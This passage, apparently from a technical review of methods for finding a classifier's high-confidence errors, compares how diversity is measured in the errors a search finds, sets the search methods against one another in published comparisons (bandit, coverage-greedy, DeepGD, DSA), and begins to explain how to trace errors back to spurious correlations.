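| 7% | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.53 |
| 12% | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.51 |

CAFD found the most faults in every comparison, but often by a small margin. On CIFAR-10, it found about 75 faults with 100 labels (a 1% budget), compared with 68 for the next-best method. With 300 labels, they found about 171 and 168. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report larger improvements because they divide each gain by the gap between the other method's rate and a perfect score. By that measure, going from 0.68 to 0.75 is a 22% improvement, although CAFD found only about 10% more faults.

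Even the smallest budgets were larger than a few dozen labels, and 1% of the ImageNet test set is 500 images. The evaluation counted errors at every confidence level, as the tests of CANARY did.

CAFD took 14 minutes to rank the 50,000 ImageNet test images, compared with less than two for DeepGini. That time excludes setup, which requires the concepts and other inputs for all 1.28 million training images. CAFD also needs the classifier's internal features and its labelled training data, so it suits developers better than people who have bought a finished classifier.

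The concept ratios are only informative if the classifier makes enough errors on its own training images. A network that has memorised nearly all of them will have ratios close to zero for every concept. The ratios also can't reveal failures on concepts missing from the training data. For the cat-and-dog test set, the researchers removed every black cat from training, so "black cat" would have no failure ratio.

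## Measuring how diverse the discovered errors are

The evaluation of CAFD counted clusters of similar errors, called faults, instead of individual errors. The idea comes from software testing, where one mistake in the code can make a program fail on hundreds of inputs, so the number of failures is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes.

*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif et al., 2024) gives an example with two sets of ten test images. The classifier gets seven images wrong in the first set and four in the second. The first set is better by error count, but several of its errors are near-duplicates, while the four in the second set come from four different faults.

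Counting errors requires only the oracle's labels, but measuring their diversity also requires a rule for when two errors are different. Researchers have used several such rules. The coverage utility builds one into the search itself, whereas the measures below can be applied to the results of any search. None of these measures depends on confidence, so a user interested in high-confidence errors has to filter out the low-confidence ones first.

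### Spread

Bennette and colleagues use spread, the average distance from an image in the pool to the nearest queried image:

spread = (sum over all images *x* in the pool of the distance from *x* to the nearest image in *Q*) / (number of images in the pool)

*Q* is the query set, and a lower value means wider sampling. Distances are straight-line distances between the images' principal components, the combinations of pixel values that vary most across the pool.

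Bennette and colleagues introduce spread as a measure of the diversity of "the discovered errors", but the formula includes every queried image, whether or not it was an error. It doesn't use the oracle's labels, so anyone could calculate the spread of a fixed list of queries before labelling any images. If a search distributes 50 queries evenly over the pool and finds five errors, all of them white chihuahuas, its spread is as good as it would be if the five errors had nothing in common. Spread can show that a search did not get stuck in one region, but not that the errors it found are varied.

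One fix is to measure the distance to the nearest discovered error instead, as the second term of the facility-location utility does. This measure is undefined until the search finds an error. It also depends on how many errors are found, not just how varied they are, because another error can only lower the average distance or leave it unchanged.

### Pairs of labels

Gao and colleagues proposed a much simpler rule in *Adaptive Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks*. Two errors are of different types if they differ in the true label or the predicted label:

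error type = (true label → predicted label)

Errors can be grouped into types by their true and predicted classes. For example, reading a handwritten 7 as a 1 is one type, and reading it as a 9 is another. With ten classes, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible types. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) plots how the number of types found grows as a person labels more images and compares the curve with the best possible one. Using the same definition, *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that methods based on neuron coverage generally discovered less varied errors than random selection.

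Counting error types needs no feature space or settings, since the oracle supplies the true label and the classifier supplies the predicted one. But the count can't measure diversity in the task that most of the founding papers studied. In a cat-and-dog pool with "cat" as the critical class, every error is a dog that the classifier calls a cat, so the count stays at one after the first error. Without a critical class, it could still only reach two.

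With many classes, the count of error types can be too low or too high. White dogs on grass and black dogs behind bars count as one type if the classifier calls them all cats. A single problem, such as poor lighting, could cause errors with dozens of different label pairs, each counted as a separate type. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues did not check whether their types correspond to distinct faults.

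Gao and colleagues' search, Adaptive Test Selection, chooses images for which the classifier's output probabilities differ. This also is not useful with two classes, because the predicted label and the confidence then fully describe the output. Within a critical class, searching for varied outputs is therefore the same as searching for varied confidence scores.

### Fault clusters

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, combine the labels with the content of the images. Their procedure is as follows:

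1. Collect every image that the classifier gets wrong, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Describe each one by 512 features from VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and add the true label and the predicted label.
3. Compress these 514 numbers to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and sparse regions as noise. Discard the noise.
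5. Count how many of the clusters contain at least one image from the set under evaluation.

Partition entropy, which was used to test the bandit's clusters, measures how unevenly errors are spread across groups that divide the whole pool. The measure here groups only the errors and gives a count.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether the clusters correspond to real faults by retraining two networks on CIFAR-10. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its images to the original training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. They did this five times per cluster. The original networks had, by definition, misclassified all these images.

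| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The large gap is good evidence that images in a cluster have something in common, but weaker evidence that their errors have a common cause. Images in the same cluster look alike and probably tend to have the same true label, so training on most of them should help with the rest whatever caused the original mistakes. A stronger test would compare each cluster with a random group of errors that have the same pair of labels. Aghababaeyan and colleagues attribute the gains on other clusters to related faults, but some of the gain may also have come from retraining itself, since a new training run tends to fix some of the old run's errors. They acknowledge that the validation is only indirect.

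The number of faults also depends on how many neighbours UMAP considers, how tightly it may pack the points, and the minimum cluster size set for HDBSCAN. If a pool contains 20 misclassified white chihuahuas and 20 misclassified white poodles, a minimum size of 10 allows two clusters, but a minimum of 30 allows at most one. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 configurations for each network and dataset. They chose among them using two standard scores for how compact and well separated the clusters are, and then inspected the features of the images in each cluster. The chosen settings produced between 85 and 187 clusters, with 85 and 137 for two small networks trained on the same handwritten digits.

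Discarding the noise removed 3% to 9% of the test errors. The discarded errors resemble few others, so a search gets no credit for finding rare errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept this because, like Bansal and Weld, they consider frequent errors more important.

The greatest practical limitation is that all the errors must be known in advance. Researchers can find them with a fully labelled dataset, but a user with 50 labels and perhaps ten errors has too few points to form reliable clusters. Researchers can therefore use fault counts to compare search methods, but a user cannot calculate them during a search.

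### Geometric diversity

Geometric diversity needs neither labels nor clusters. Put the feature vectors of the images in the rows of a matrix *V*. Then

geometric diversity = det(*V* *V*ᵀ)

where *V*ᵀ is *V* with its rows and columns swapped and det is the determinant. The result is the square of the volume of the solid whose edges are the feature vectors. With two images and two features, the solid is a parallelogram. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) point in nearly the same direction and give a squared area of 0.01. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and give 1.

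To test whether this volume reflects real variety, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took sets of 100 images from a single class and gradually replaced some with images from other classes. Geometric diversity rose steadily as the number of classes increased. The standard deviation of the features rose less regularly, and a measure comparing how well the sets compressed did not rise consistently.

They then drew 60 random samples at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for six combinations of network and dataset. For each of the 30 groups, they calculated the rank correlation between a measure and the number of fault clusters the samples reached. They did the same for neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of images activates, and for six related coverage measures.

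| Measure | Significant positive correlations with fault count, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Six other coverage measures | 0 to 5 each |

Geometric diversity was clearly the best of these, but its correlations were modest, mostly between 0.25 and 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ranks. With 60 samples, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 to be significant, so several of the 30 were only just significant.

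The comparison also favours geometric diversity, because the volume and the fault clusters are both computed from VGG-16 features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by clustering the whole test set, including correct predictions, and found that samples covering more of these clusters did not cover significantly more faults. This is somewhat reassuring, but they would also have found no relationship if the clusters were so large that almost every sample covered all of them.

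It is harder to explain why preliminary experiments showed no significant correlation between geometric diversity and the share of images that the classifier got wrong. In small random samples, the numbers of errors and faults should be almost the same. On CIFAR-10, the 12-layer network misclassifies about 17 of 100 random images. If its 187 clusters were equally large, those errors would fall into about 16 of them. Geometric diversity could correlate with the number of faults but not the number of errors only if the clusters were very unequal in size.

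The volume is zero if the set contains a duplicate image or has more images than features. Volumes also can't be compared between sets of different sizes, such as five errors and three, because the effect of adding an image depends on the length of its vector. Adding an image whose vector is at right angles to all the others multiplies the squared volume by 4 if the vector has length 2, but divides it by 4 if the length is 0.5. Like spread, geometric diversity measures the diversity of errors only if someone first removes the correct predictions from the set.

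*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) avoids the problem of set size by expressing diversity as an effective number of different items. Three completely dissimilar errors score 3, while five errors with pairwise similarities of 0.9 score about 1.5.

However, both measures can move in the wrong direction. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with three items whose pairwise similarities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The determinant of their similarity matrix is 0.278. Raising the first similarity to 0.3 should reduce diversity, but the determinant rises to 0.312. In another example from the paper, the Vendi Score falls when one item moves away from the other two.

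The average distance between items has a different flaw. For 16 points in a square, it is highest when four points coincide at each corner, and lower when the points are spread over the square. Mironov and Prokhorenkova require a measure to rise whenever any distance grows, to be higher with a new item than with a duplicate, and to change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined met all three conditions. They constructed two that do, but these take too long to compute for practical use. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proposes another measure. When one of three distances grew, this measure rose, while the Vendi Score and the determinant fell.

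### Two sets of errors

How diverse a set of errors appears can depend heavily on the measure used. Suppose a classifier labels every animal in a pool as a cat with high confidence, but some of the animals are dogs.

The pool has three groups of equal size, each containing both cats and dogs. The groups show pale animals, animals behind bars and animals in dim light. Images in the same group are 1 apart in feature space, and images in different groups are 10 apart. Searches A and B each label images from all three groups. Search A finds five errors, all white chihuahuas from the pale group. Search B finds three errors, one from each group.

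| Measure | Search A | Search B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 5 | 3 | (A finds more) |
| Label pairs | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Clusters with an error | 1 | 3 | B |
| Spread (distance to nearest queried image) | about 1 | about 1 | Tie |
| Average distance from the pool to the nearest error | about 7 | about 1 | B |
| Average distance between errors | 1 | 10 | B |

Search A is ahead only on the number of errors. The two searches score the same on label pairs, because every error is a dog classified as a cat, and on spread, because both queried all three groups. They differ in the average distance to the nearest error, which for search A is 1 in the pale group and 10 in the other two, or 7 overall.

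### How the feature space decides what is different

The distances in this example are between features that describe the animal and its surroundings. With raw pixels instead, search A's five chihuahuas would be far apart if their backgrounds had different colours, and search B's three dogs would be close together if they all filled the frame with similar shades of brown. The distance measures would then rank search A as more diverse, and the clusters could change in the same way, but the number of errors and the label pairs would stay the same.

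Features from a pretrained network reflect what that network learned to distinguish. VGG-16 was trained on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, so its features probably separate chihuahuas from poodles well. If the classifier under test misclassifies both because of white fur, a diversity measure based on those features will count one problem as two. Ideal features would group errors by cause, but the user is still trying to find the causes.

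Diversity can also be measured using words that describe the images. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) describes each image by its ten closest concepts, as CAFD does. It then pools the concepts from all the images and calculates the entropy of their shares of the total.

Five images of chihuahuas with the same ten concepts score 3.3 bits, and three images of dogs with no concepts in common score 4.9. A user can read the concepts to see why one set scored higher, but can't interpret a volume in 512 dimensions this way.

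The concept score agreed closely with geometric diversity. The rank correlation was at least 0.90 on three datasets when the concepts came from CLIP, and between 0.76 and 0.94 when they came from a similar model, SigLIP. But Abbasishahkoo and colleagues created the test sets by gradually adding classes, so any reasonable measure should have risen with the number of classes. The agreement doesn't show that the two measures would rank two sets of misclassified dogs in the same order. Users who have to rely on such measures can at least calculate them in more than one feature space and distrust a ranking that changes from one space to another.

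### Errors with known causes

The strongest test is to use errors whose causes are known and count how many of those causes a search finds. This avoids the choice of features. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) used known causes to test clustering methods. They introduced problems such as poor lighting and badly configured cameras into six image-processing tasks, including detecting drowsy drivers and children left in cars. They compared 99 combinations of features, dimension reduction and clustering algorithms.

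With the best combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. The best single combination used features from a pretrained network with UMAP and DBSCAN, which is closely related to HDBSCAN. These results support the general design of the fault clusters. However, neither percentage falls if the method splits one cause into several clusters, which would inflate a fault count. Planted problems such as poor lighting also change the whole image, so they may be easier to group than natural errors.

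The causes of errors are rarely known outside such experiments. Nobody has a complete list of the reasons a bought classifier fails, and a single error can have several causes, such as pale fur and a pale background. The cat-and-dog test set has only one planted bias, which doesn't account for all the errors. Testing whether a search finds diverse errors would require a pool with several planted causes and a record of which images each one affects.

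## Direct comparisons of the searches

Several papers compare these searches on the same pools, and their results conflict, most sharply on lowest-confidence-first ranking. This ranking found fewer errors than the bandit search in the earliest comparison but more in a later one. One paper reported that the coverage-greedy search increased coverage more than lowest-confidence-first ranking did, and the next paper reported the opposite.

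### The bandit against four simple searches

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their full method, which combines clustering with a bandit, with random sampling, ranking images from lowest to highest confidence, and two outlier searches that had access to the classifier's training data. One outlier search ranked images by their average distance from all the training images and the other by their distance from the nearest one, both starting with the most distant. The budget was 20% of the pool.

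The bandit had the lowest cumulative regret on all four datasets. On the cat-and-dog images, where every label cost the same, this means it found the most errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues plotted the results as curves without giving the numbers, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

The outlier searches did worse than the bandit despite their extra information, probably because of the planted bias. The training data contained white cats, so a white dog was not unusual in colour. An outlier search would skip it and pick photographs that were unusual in other ways.

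### Coverage as the measure

Bansal and Weld compared the searches using the coverage utility from their own paper. They also computed the coverage of the omniscient greedy search. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the other two columns.

| Dataset | Gain of Greedy-conf over the bandit | Greedy-conf, share of omniscient search | Bandit, share of omniscient search |
|---|---|---|---|
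| Sentences, subjective or objective | 24% | 63% | about 51% |
| Sentences, positive or negative | 43% | 59% | about 41% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% | about 52% |
| Cat-and-dog images | 46% | 48% | about 33% |

Greedy-conf had its largest lead over the bandit on the images, but it also fell furthest short of the omniscient search on them. Measuring distance in raw pixels may explain the shortfall.

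Bansal and Weld's version of the bandit chose a cluster by the usual rule but then labelled the image with the highest expected reward in that cluster, instead of a random one. Even with this help, it came below lowest-confidence-first ranking. They had expected this result because the bandit was not designed for a utility with diminishing returns. That is a good reason for it to lose to Greedy-conf, but lowest-confidence-first ranking was not designed for coverage either and may have won by finding more errors.

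The most direct evidence on variety is that Greedy-conf's first five errors were visibly more varied than the tabbies found by the optimal bandit policy, but five images from one dataset are weak evidence. The optimal policy is also given the cluster with the most errors. A real bandit has to explore, so it would probably find more varied errors.

### The result reverses on repeated samples

Maurer and Bennette repeated the coverage comparison on the data Bansal and Weld had shared. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each dataset and gave each search 100 labels per sample. On all four datasets, lowest-confidence-first ranking had higher median coverage than the coverage-greedy search. They inspected the query sets and found that the ranking's sets contained more errors.

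A search designed to maximize a utility can still score lower on it than another search, because it has to guess where the errors are. This also happened with the facility-location search. On the subjective-or-objective sentences, it usually reached slightly less facility-location utility than lowest-confidence-first ranking, and on the positive-or-negative sentences the two were about level. It did better than the ranking on the Amazon reviews and the cat-and-dog images, though its results varied more from sample to sample.

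They then compared four searches by the standardized discovery ratio (SDR), the number of errors found divided by the number expected from the confidence scores. All four did about equally well on both sets of sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the 0.65 threshold. On the cat-and-dog images, the facility-location search had a median SDR 1.2 times that of the coverage-greedy search and 1.6 times that of the bandit search and of lowest-confidence-first ranking. The facility-location search also typically had the highest SDR on the Amazon reviews.

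### Five searches on calibrated networks

Bennette and colleagues used three sets of images, each with a different cause of error. The first was the cat-and-dog images. The second was the faces converted to grey, which a network trained on colour photographs classified as male or female. The third was footwear, and the network that separated shoes from other footwear was trained for 75 passes through the data when 25 were enough. They ran each search 1,000 times on each set, with 50 labels and a new random pool of 2,000 images each time.

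The search by adversarial distance had the highest SDR on all three datasets. After 20 labels on the cat-and-dog images, it had found four times as many errors as the confidence scores predicted (an SDR of 4). The bandit, the coverage-greedy search, lowest-confidence-first ranking and random sampling had found almost exactly the predicted number. These four searches had SDRs of nearly 2 on the faces and near 1 on the footwear.

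Lowest-confidence-first ranking and the coverage-greedy search found the most errors because they chose images the classifier was less confident about. For example, adversarial distance might choose images with an average confidence of 0.90, and lowest-confidence-first ranking images with an average of 0.66. After 20 labels, adversarial distance would find eight errors at an SDR of 4, and the ranking would find about seven at an SDR of 1. After 50 labels, adversarial distance would find 11 errors at an SDR of 2.2, and the ranking would find 17 with its SDR still at 1. The choice between them would then depend on the labeling budget and on how much the user values confident errors.

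Bennette and colleagues left the facility-location search out of their comparison, although two of the three researchers had designed it, so it is unclear whether that search would have beaten adversarial distance on the same networks.

On the cat-and-dog images, neither of the two adaptive searches, the bandit and the coverage-greedy search, had a higher SDR than random sampling. Their SDR should have been higher if the oracle's answers had led them to groups with unusually many errors, so 50 answers seem to have provided almost no information about where the errors were.

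### Explaining the contradictions

| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Errors found (images) | Bandit ahead of lowest-confidence-first |
| Bansal and Weld | Coverage | Coverage-greedy first, lowest-confidence-first second, bandit third |
| Maurer and Bennette | Coverage | Lowest-confidence-first ahead of coverage-greedy |
| Maurer and Bennette | SDR (cat-and-dog images) | Facility-location first, coverage-greedy second, the bandit and lowest-confidence-first level |
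| Bennette and colleagues | Errors found | Lowest-confidence-first and coverage-greedy ahead of the others |
| Bennette and colleagues | SDR | Adversarial distance first, the others about level |

Some of these results are compatible, since a search can find the most errors and still have an SDR of 1. But the table contains three real conflicts. Nobody has run the experiments that would settle them by changing one condition at a time, so the explanations below are conjectures.

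Lakkaraju et al. and Bennette et al. both compared the bandit with lowest-confidence-first ranking by counting errors on cat-and-dog images, but they got opposite results. With a calibrated classifier and a threshold of 0.65, lowest-confidence-first ranking finds an error with about one label in three. The bandit can only beat this rate if more than a third of the images in some cluster are errors and it finds that cluster early enough.

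The original experiment suited the bandit because it had a large budget and built its clusters from the classifier's own features. Most images in the cluster of white chihuahuas were probably errors, because the training data contained no white dogs. In the later experiment, only black cats were missing from the training data, the clusters were built from pixels, and the budget was 2.5% of the pool. The classifiers also differed. The original experiment used a decision tree, which typically gives the same confidence to every image that ends in the same branch, so the resulting ranking is coarse.

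**Coverage.** Bansal and Weld used different networks on the images than Maurer and Bennette did, but this can't explain the whole reversal because it also occurred on the subjective-or-objective sentences, where both pairs used logistic regression on single words and the same critical class. They differed in pool size and in how they prepared the features for measuring distance. Bansal and Weld describe one test set of up to 5,000 items per dataset, without repeated sampling, so their ranking may partly reflect the particular pool they used.

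The number of errors found could matter too. Suppose a pool has ten groups of equal size, errors are equally common in each, and one error is enough to cover a group. The table compares a search whose errors fall into groups at random with a perfect search that spreads its errors as widely as possible.

| Errors found | Groups covered at random | Groups covered by a perfect search |
|---|---|---|
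| 5 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 33 | 9.7 | 10 |

With 100 labels, lowest-confidence-first ranking would find about 33 errors if the classifier were calibrated. With that many errors, choosing their positions carefully would add little. In a real pool, additional errors also improve coverage within a group, so 33 errors found without regard to position could well provide better coverage than 20 carefully placed ones.

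On the cat-and-dog images, Maurer and Bennette found that the coverage-greedy search had a median SDR about a third higher than that of lowest-confidence-first ranking. Bennette and colleagues, who had corrected their networks' confidence by temperature scaling, found almost no difference. Maurer and Bennette describe no such correction, and their network was overconfident mostly at higher confidence, a range that a coverage-greedy search sometimes samples but lowest-confidence-first ranking does not.

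Temperature scaling also changes the pool, so two searches can use the same photographs, network and threshold but search different pools. With two classes and a temperature of 2, an image needs an original confidence of 0.775 to stay above 0.65 after scaling. All the images between 0.65 and 0.775 drop out, including those that would have been labelled first under lowest-confidence-first ranking.

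### Does it matter whether a search rewards diversity?

Bennette and colleagues found that all five searches sampled the pool about equally widely. The coverage-greedy search, which rewards wide coverage, did no better than the others. They concluded that searches probably don't get stuck in areas with many errors, a problem Bansal and Weld had feared.

This is a weak test of the fear that a search will get stuck, which happens when it finds a rich group of errors and keeps returning to it. On two of the three datasets, the bandit found errors at about the rate the confidence scores predicted, so it had apparently found no such group. Adversarial distance did find a rich source of errors in the cat-and-dog pool. Its errors had an ordinary spread, but the first six were all dogs with light fur or on a light background.

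A reward for diversity should help most when a classifier has one large weakness and several small ones. In the example above with ten groups, 20 random errors cover 8.8 groups on average if errors are equally common in every group, but only 2.8 if 90% of the errors are in one group and the rest are divided equally among the other nine. In the second case, a search that left the group with most of the errors after a few discoveries could cover more groups, provided that its features distinguished them.

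Han and colleagues compared their search, which looks for disagreement between image features and human captions, with the bandit and the coverage-greedy search. They counted the errors among the selected images, then added these images to the training data and measured how well the retrained classifier recognised the three classes missing from the original data.

Han and colleagues' search found more errors than either of the other two. But when they selected up to 500 images, the coverage-greedy search led to a better retrained classifier. They explain that it chose a more balanced mixture of the missing classes, while their own search favoured the classes with the most problematic predictions. Beyond 500 images, their search had collected enough of every class and led to the better classifier. Another error from a well-represented class was therefore less useful than one from a neglected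 class, as the coverage utility assumes.

The comparison leaves out random sampling, which would also have found many errors from all three missing classes. The coverage-greedy search may have done well because it sampled broadly rather than because it estimated coverage accurately.

### Combining uncertainty with diversity

Software testing researchers have had a similar argument, with larger budgets and usually without a confidence threshold. Aghababaeyan and colleagues designed DeepGD to find errors that are both numerous and different. It chooses the entire query set before the oracle labels anything, using a genetic algorithm that improves many candidate sets at once:

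1. Create 700 random sets of images, each as large as the budget.
2. Score each set by its average DeepGini score, which measures uncertainty, and by its geometric diversity.
3. Create new sets by joining the most uncertain images of one set to the most uncertain images of another.
4. In some of the new sets, find the 2% of images with the lowest uncertainty. Replace the half of these that add least to diversity with random images.
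5. Keep the better sets and return to step 3, for 300 rounds in total.
6. Among the sets that offer the best trade-offs between the two scores, choose the one closest to the highest value of both.

They tested DeepGD on six combinations of small networks and image datasets. The measure was the fault detection rate, the share of the faults that anyone could find with the budget. These are the averages over the six combinations:

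| Labels | Random sampling | DeepGini | Lowest-confidence-first | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| 300 | 21% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| 500 | 31% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

Most of the improvement over random sampling comes from uncertainty. Diversity adds about three percentage points at 100 labels and less than two at 500, which fits the pattern in the ten groups. Aghababaeyan and colleagues stress that DeepGD was reliable, since the second-best method varied between combinations. For example, with 300 labels on one handwritten-digit network, DeepGini reached 44% and DeepGD 54%, but ranking inputs from lowest to highest confidence reached 53%.

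The small lead also depends on the details of the genetic algorithm. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried four variants that replaced or simplified step 3 or step 4. With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, the variants had fault detection rates of 49% to 54%, compared with 55% for lowest-confidence-first ranking. On photographs of clothes, the variants reached 31% to 38%, compared with 39%. Adding diversity to uncertainty therefore didn't improve results until the researchers had tuned the algorithm, which they did on two of the six combinations in the final comparison.

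The measure also favours DeepGD because its diversity score and the fault clusters both use VGG-16 features. In a significance test, DeepGD's lead over each rival was unlikely to be due to chance, but the test treated 18 results as independent, although they came from only six networks at three budgets.

Diversity made a larger difference to retraining. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 300 selected images to the training data and tested the retrained networks on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered images. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 percentage points with DeepGD's selection and 7.3 with the images the networks were least confident about. This agrees with the result of Han and colleagues for smaller selections.

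### The case for targeting errors alone

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, reject diversity as a guide for choosing test inputs. Ordinary software can fail in many ways, so testers use varied inputs to try to run every part of the code. When they look for one specific kind of bug, they do better with inputs that bring the program closer to it. Wang and colleagues argue that testing a classifier is this second kind of search because it has a precise goal, which is to find an input that the classifier gets wrong.

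Their main score measures how close an image is to being misclassified. It is the highest logit of any incorrect class minus the logit of the correct class, so a positive score means an error. If the logits are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "horse" and the image shows a cat, the score is 4 − 5 = −1.

One test of the score used labelled images that were rotated, blurred, shifted or otherwise altered. The search kept the highest-scoring version of each image and altered it again, for five rounds. One network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 67.7% to 3.1% after one round and 0.01% after five. A method from earlier work on diversity instead kept the versions that most changed the network's internal activity, and accuracy fell to 7.3% after one round and 0.8% after five. When the changes were too small for people to notice, the diversity methods rarely produced an error.

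These experiments make a good case against defining diversity as a large difference between an image and its altered copy, which is what the rival method rewards. DeepGD and the coverage utility instead reward differences among the selected images. Wang and colleagues counted how many images became errors, so errors with the same cause would each count as a success.

Their score also offers nothing new in an unlabelled pool, where the correct class is unknown and the obvious substitute is the predicted class. For an unaltered image, the score is then the second-highest logit minus the highest. With two classes, ranking images by this score gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest confidence, which puts the confident errors last.

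Wang and colleagues accept that diversity matters for finding bias. Test images that all come from one group of people can't reveal that a classifier treats another group worse. A classifier that fails on white dogs has the same kind of problem, so this exception covers much of what a search for high-confidence errors is meant to find.

### Counting errors and counting clusters

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on images, film reviews and Android apps. The test data included ordinary data and data that had changed in various ways, such as corrupted images or a different mix of classes. The budgets were 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels.

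For classification, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) found the most errors, an average of 105, compared with 59 for DeepGini. DSA compares the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on the training images, and selects the most surprising images. The ranking of the methods changed little across the kinds of altered data.

Counting clusters of similar errors gives a different picture of the image results. The table gives averages over the seven settings that used handwritten characters, the only images in the classification tests.

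| Method | Errors found | Clusters with an error |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 86 | 11.8 |
| DeepGini | 70 | 12.0 |
| Geometric diversity alone | 14 | 2.9 |
| Random sampling | 14 | 3.0 |

DSA found more errors than random sampling, but they did not come from more clusters. The contrast was greatest when half the images had been altered to fool the network. All 125 images that DSA selected were errors, but they came from an average of only 6.8 clusters. Random sampling found half as many errors, from an average of 11.3 clusters.

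Selecting images for diversity alone also did poorly in the table. It found no more errors or clusters than random sampling, because the network classifies most of the images in a varied selection correctly. Rewarding diversity therefore requires a good estimate of which images are errors.

DSA did much worse in the tests of DeepGD, where its average fault detection rate with 100 labels was 30%, compared with 42% for DeepGini. One possible reason is that the networks were less accurate. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately trained some of theirs less well than they could have, and all six had accuracies between 83% and 88%. Among the three networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on ordinary digits, DSA found fewer errors than DeepGini on the least accurate one (94.9%) and more on the other two, but three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

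Zhang and colleagues also measured the improvement from retraining, but in a way that puts successful searches at a disadvantage. They first removed the selected images from the test set, so a search that found more errors left fewer for retraining to correct. Their most accurate digit network made 132 errors on 10,000 images. DSA's selection removed about 60 of these, so retraining could raise accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 after random sampling. The actual gains were 0.4 and 1.0 points. Random sampling still achieved a larger share of its possible gain, but its advantage by this measure is smaller than in the raw gains.

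These digit networks had fewer than 90,000 parameters, and the networks in the other comparisons were also small by current standards. The tests of CAFD were much larger in scale and included ImageNet photographs. CAFD found the most clusters of errors at every budget, even though it does not reward diversity. On large image sets, a better estimate of where the errors are may therefore increase the variety of errors found as well as their number.

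## From a set of errors to a spurious correlation

A user who has found ten dogs that a classifier confidently calls cats still doesn't know why it does so. One common cause is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but doesn't define the class. If most of the cats in the training photographs are pale, a classifier can learn that a pale animal is a cat. Getting from the errors to this explanation takes five steps:

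1. Collect confident errors.
2. Look for a feature that they share, such as pale fur.
3. Check whether correctly classified images have the feature just as often.
4. Check whether the feature and the predicted label occur together in the training data.
5. Change the feature, leave the rest of the image alone, and see whether the prediction changes.

Step 4 can show that the dataset contains the correlation, but it takes step 5 to show that the classifier uses the feature. Step 5 can't show where the classifier learned to use it. Someone who bought a classifier usually has to skip step 4 because they can't get the training data.

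### Comparing errors with correct predictions

People often stop after step 2, when the errors look convincingly alike. The table shows why that isn't enough. In each of two imaginary test sets of 1,000 dogs, the classifier misclassifies 50 dogs as cats, and 40 of those 50 are pale.

| | Pale dogs | Pale dogs called cats | Other dogs | Other dogs called cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set 1 | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
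| Test set 2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 10 (1.25%) |

The two sets of errors look the same. In the first test set, most misclassified dogs are pale only because most dogs in the set are pale. In the second, a pale dog is 16 times as likely as another dog to be classified as a cat.

The user also needs to compare the misclassified dogs with dogs that the classifier recognised. Those dogs are outside a pool confined to the critical class "cat", so finding them requires extra labels. The correct predictions inside the pool are all cats, and if the classifier relies on pale fur, most of them are pale too, so the bias itself makes them look like the errors. In the second test set, a random sample of 50 pale dogs would contain about ten errors, while a random sample of 50 other dogs would contain fewer than one.

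Limiting the search to a critical class also excludes one of the two kinds of error that a spurious correlation can cause. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays by looking for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a classifier tends to report a collapsed lung in healthy patients who have a drain, and to miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet. A search with "collapsed lung" as the critical class can find only the false alarms, although the missed patients are in more danger.

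### What the searches found in the cat-and-dog photographs

Lakkaraju and colleagues examined three of the clusters their bandit searched. The bandit drew often from the clusters of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and much less from the cluster of white cats. This fits the bias they had planted in the training data, where all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. A classifier that calls every animal a cat unless it is black would be right about the white cats and wrong about both groups of dogs.

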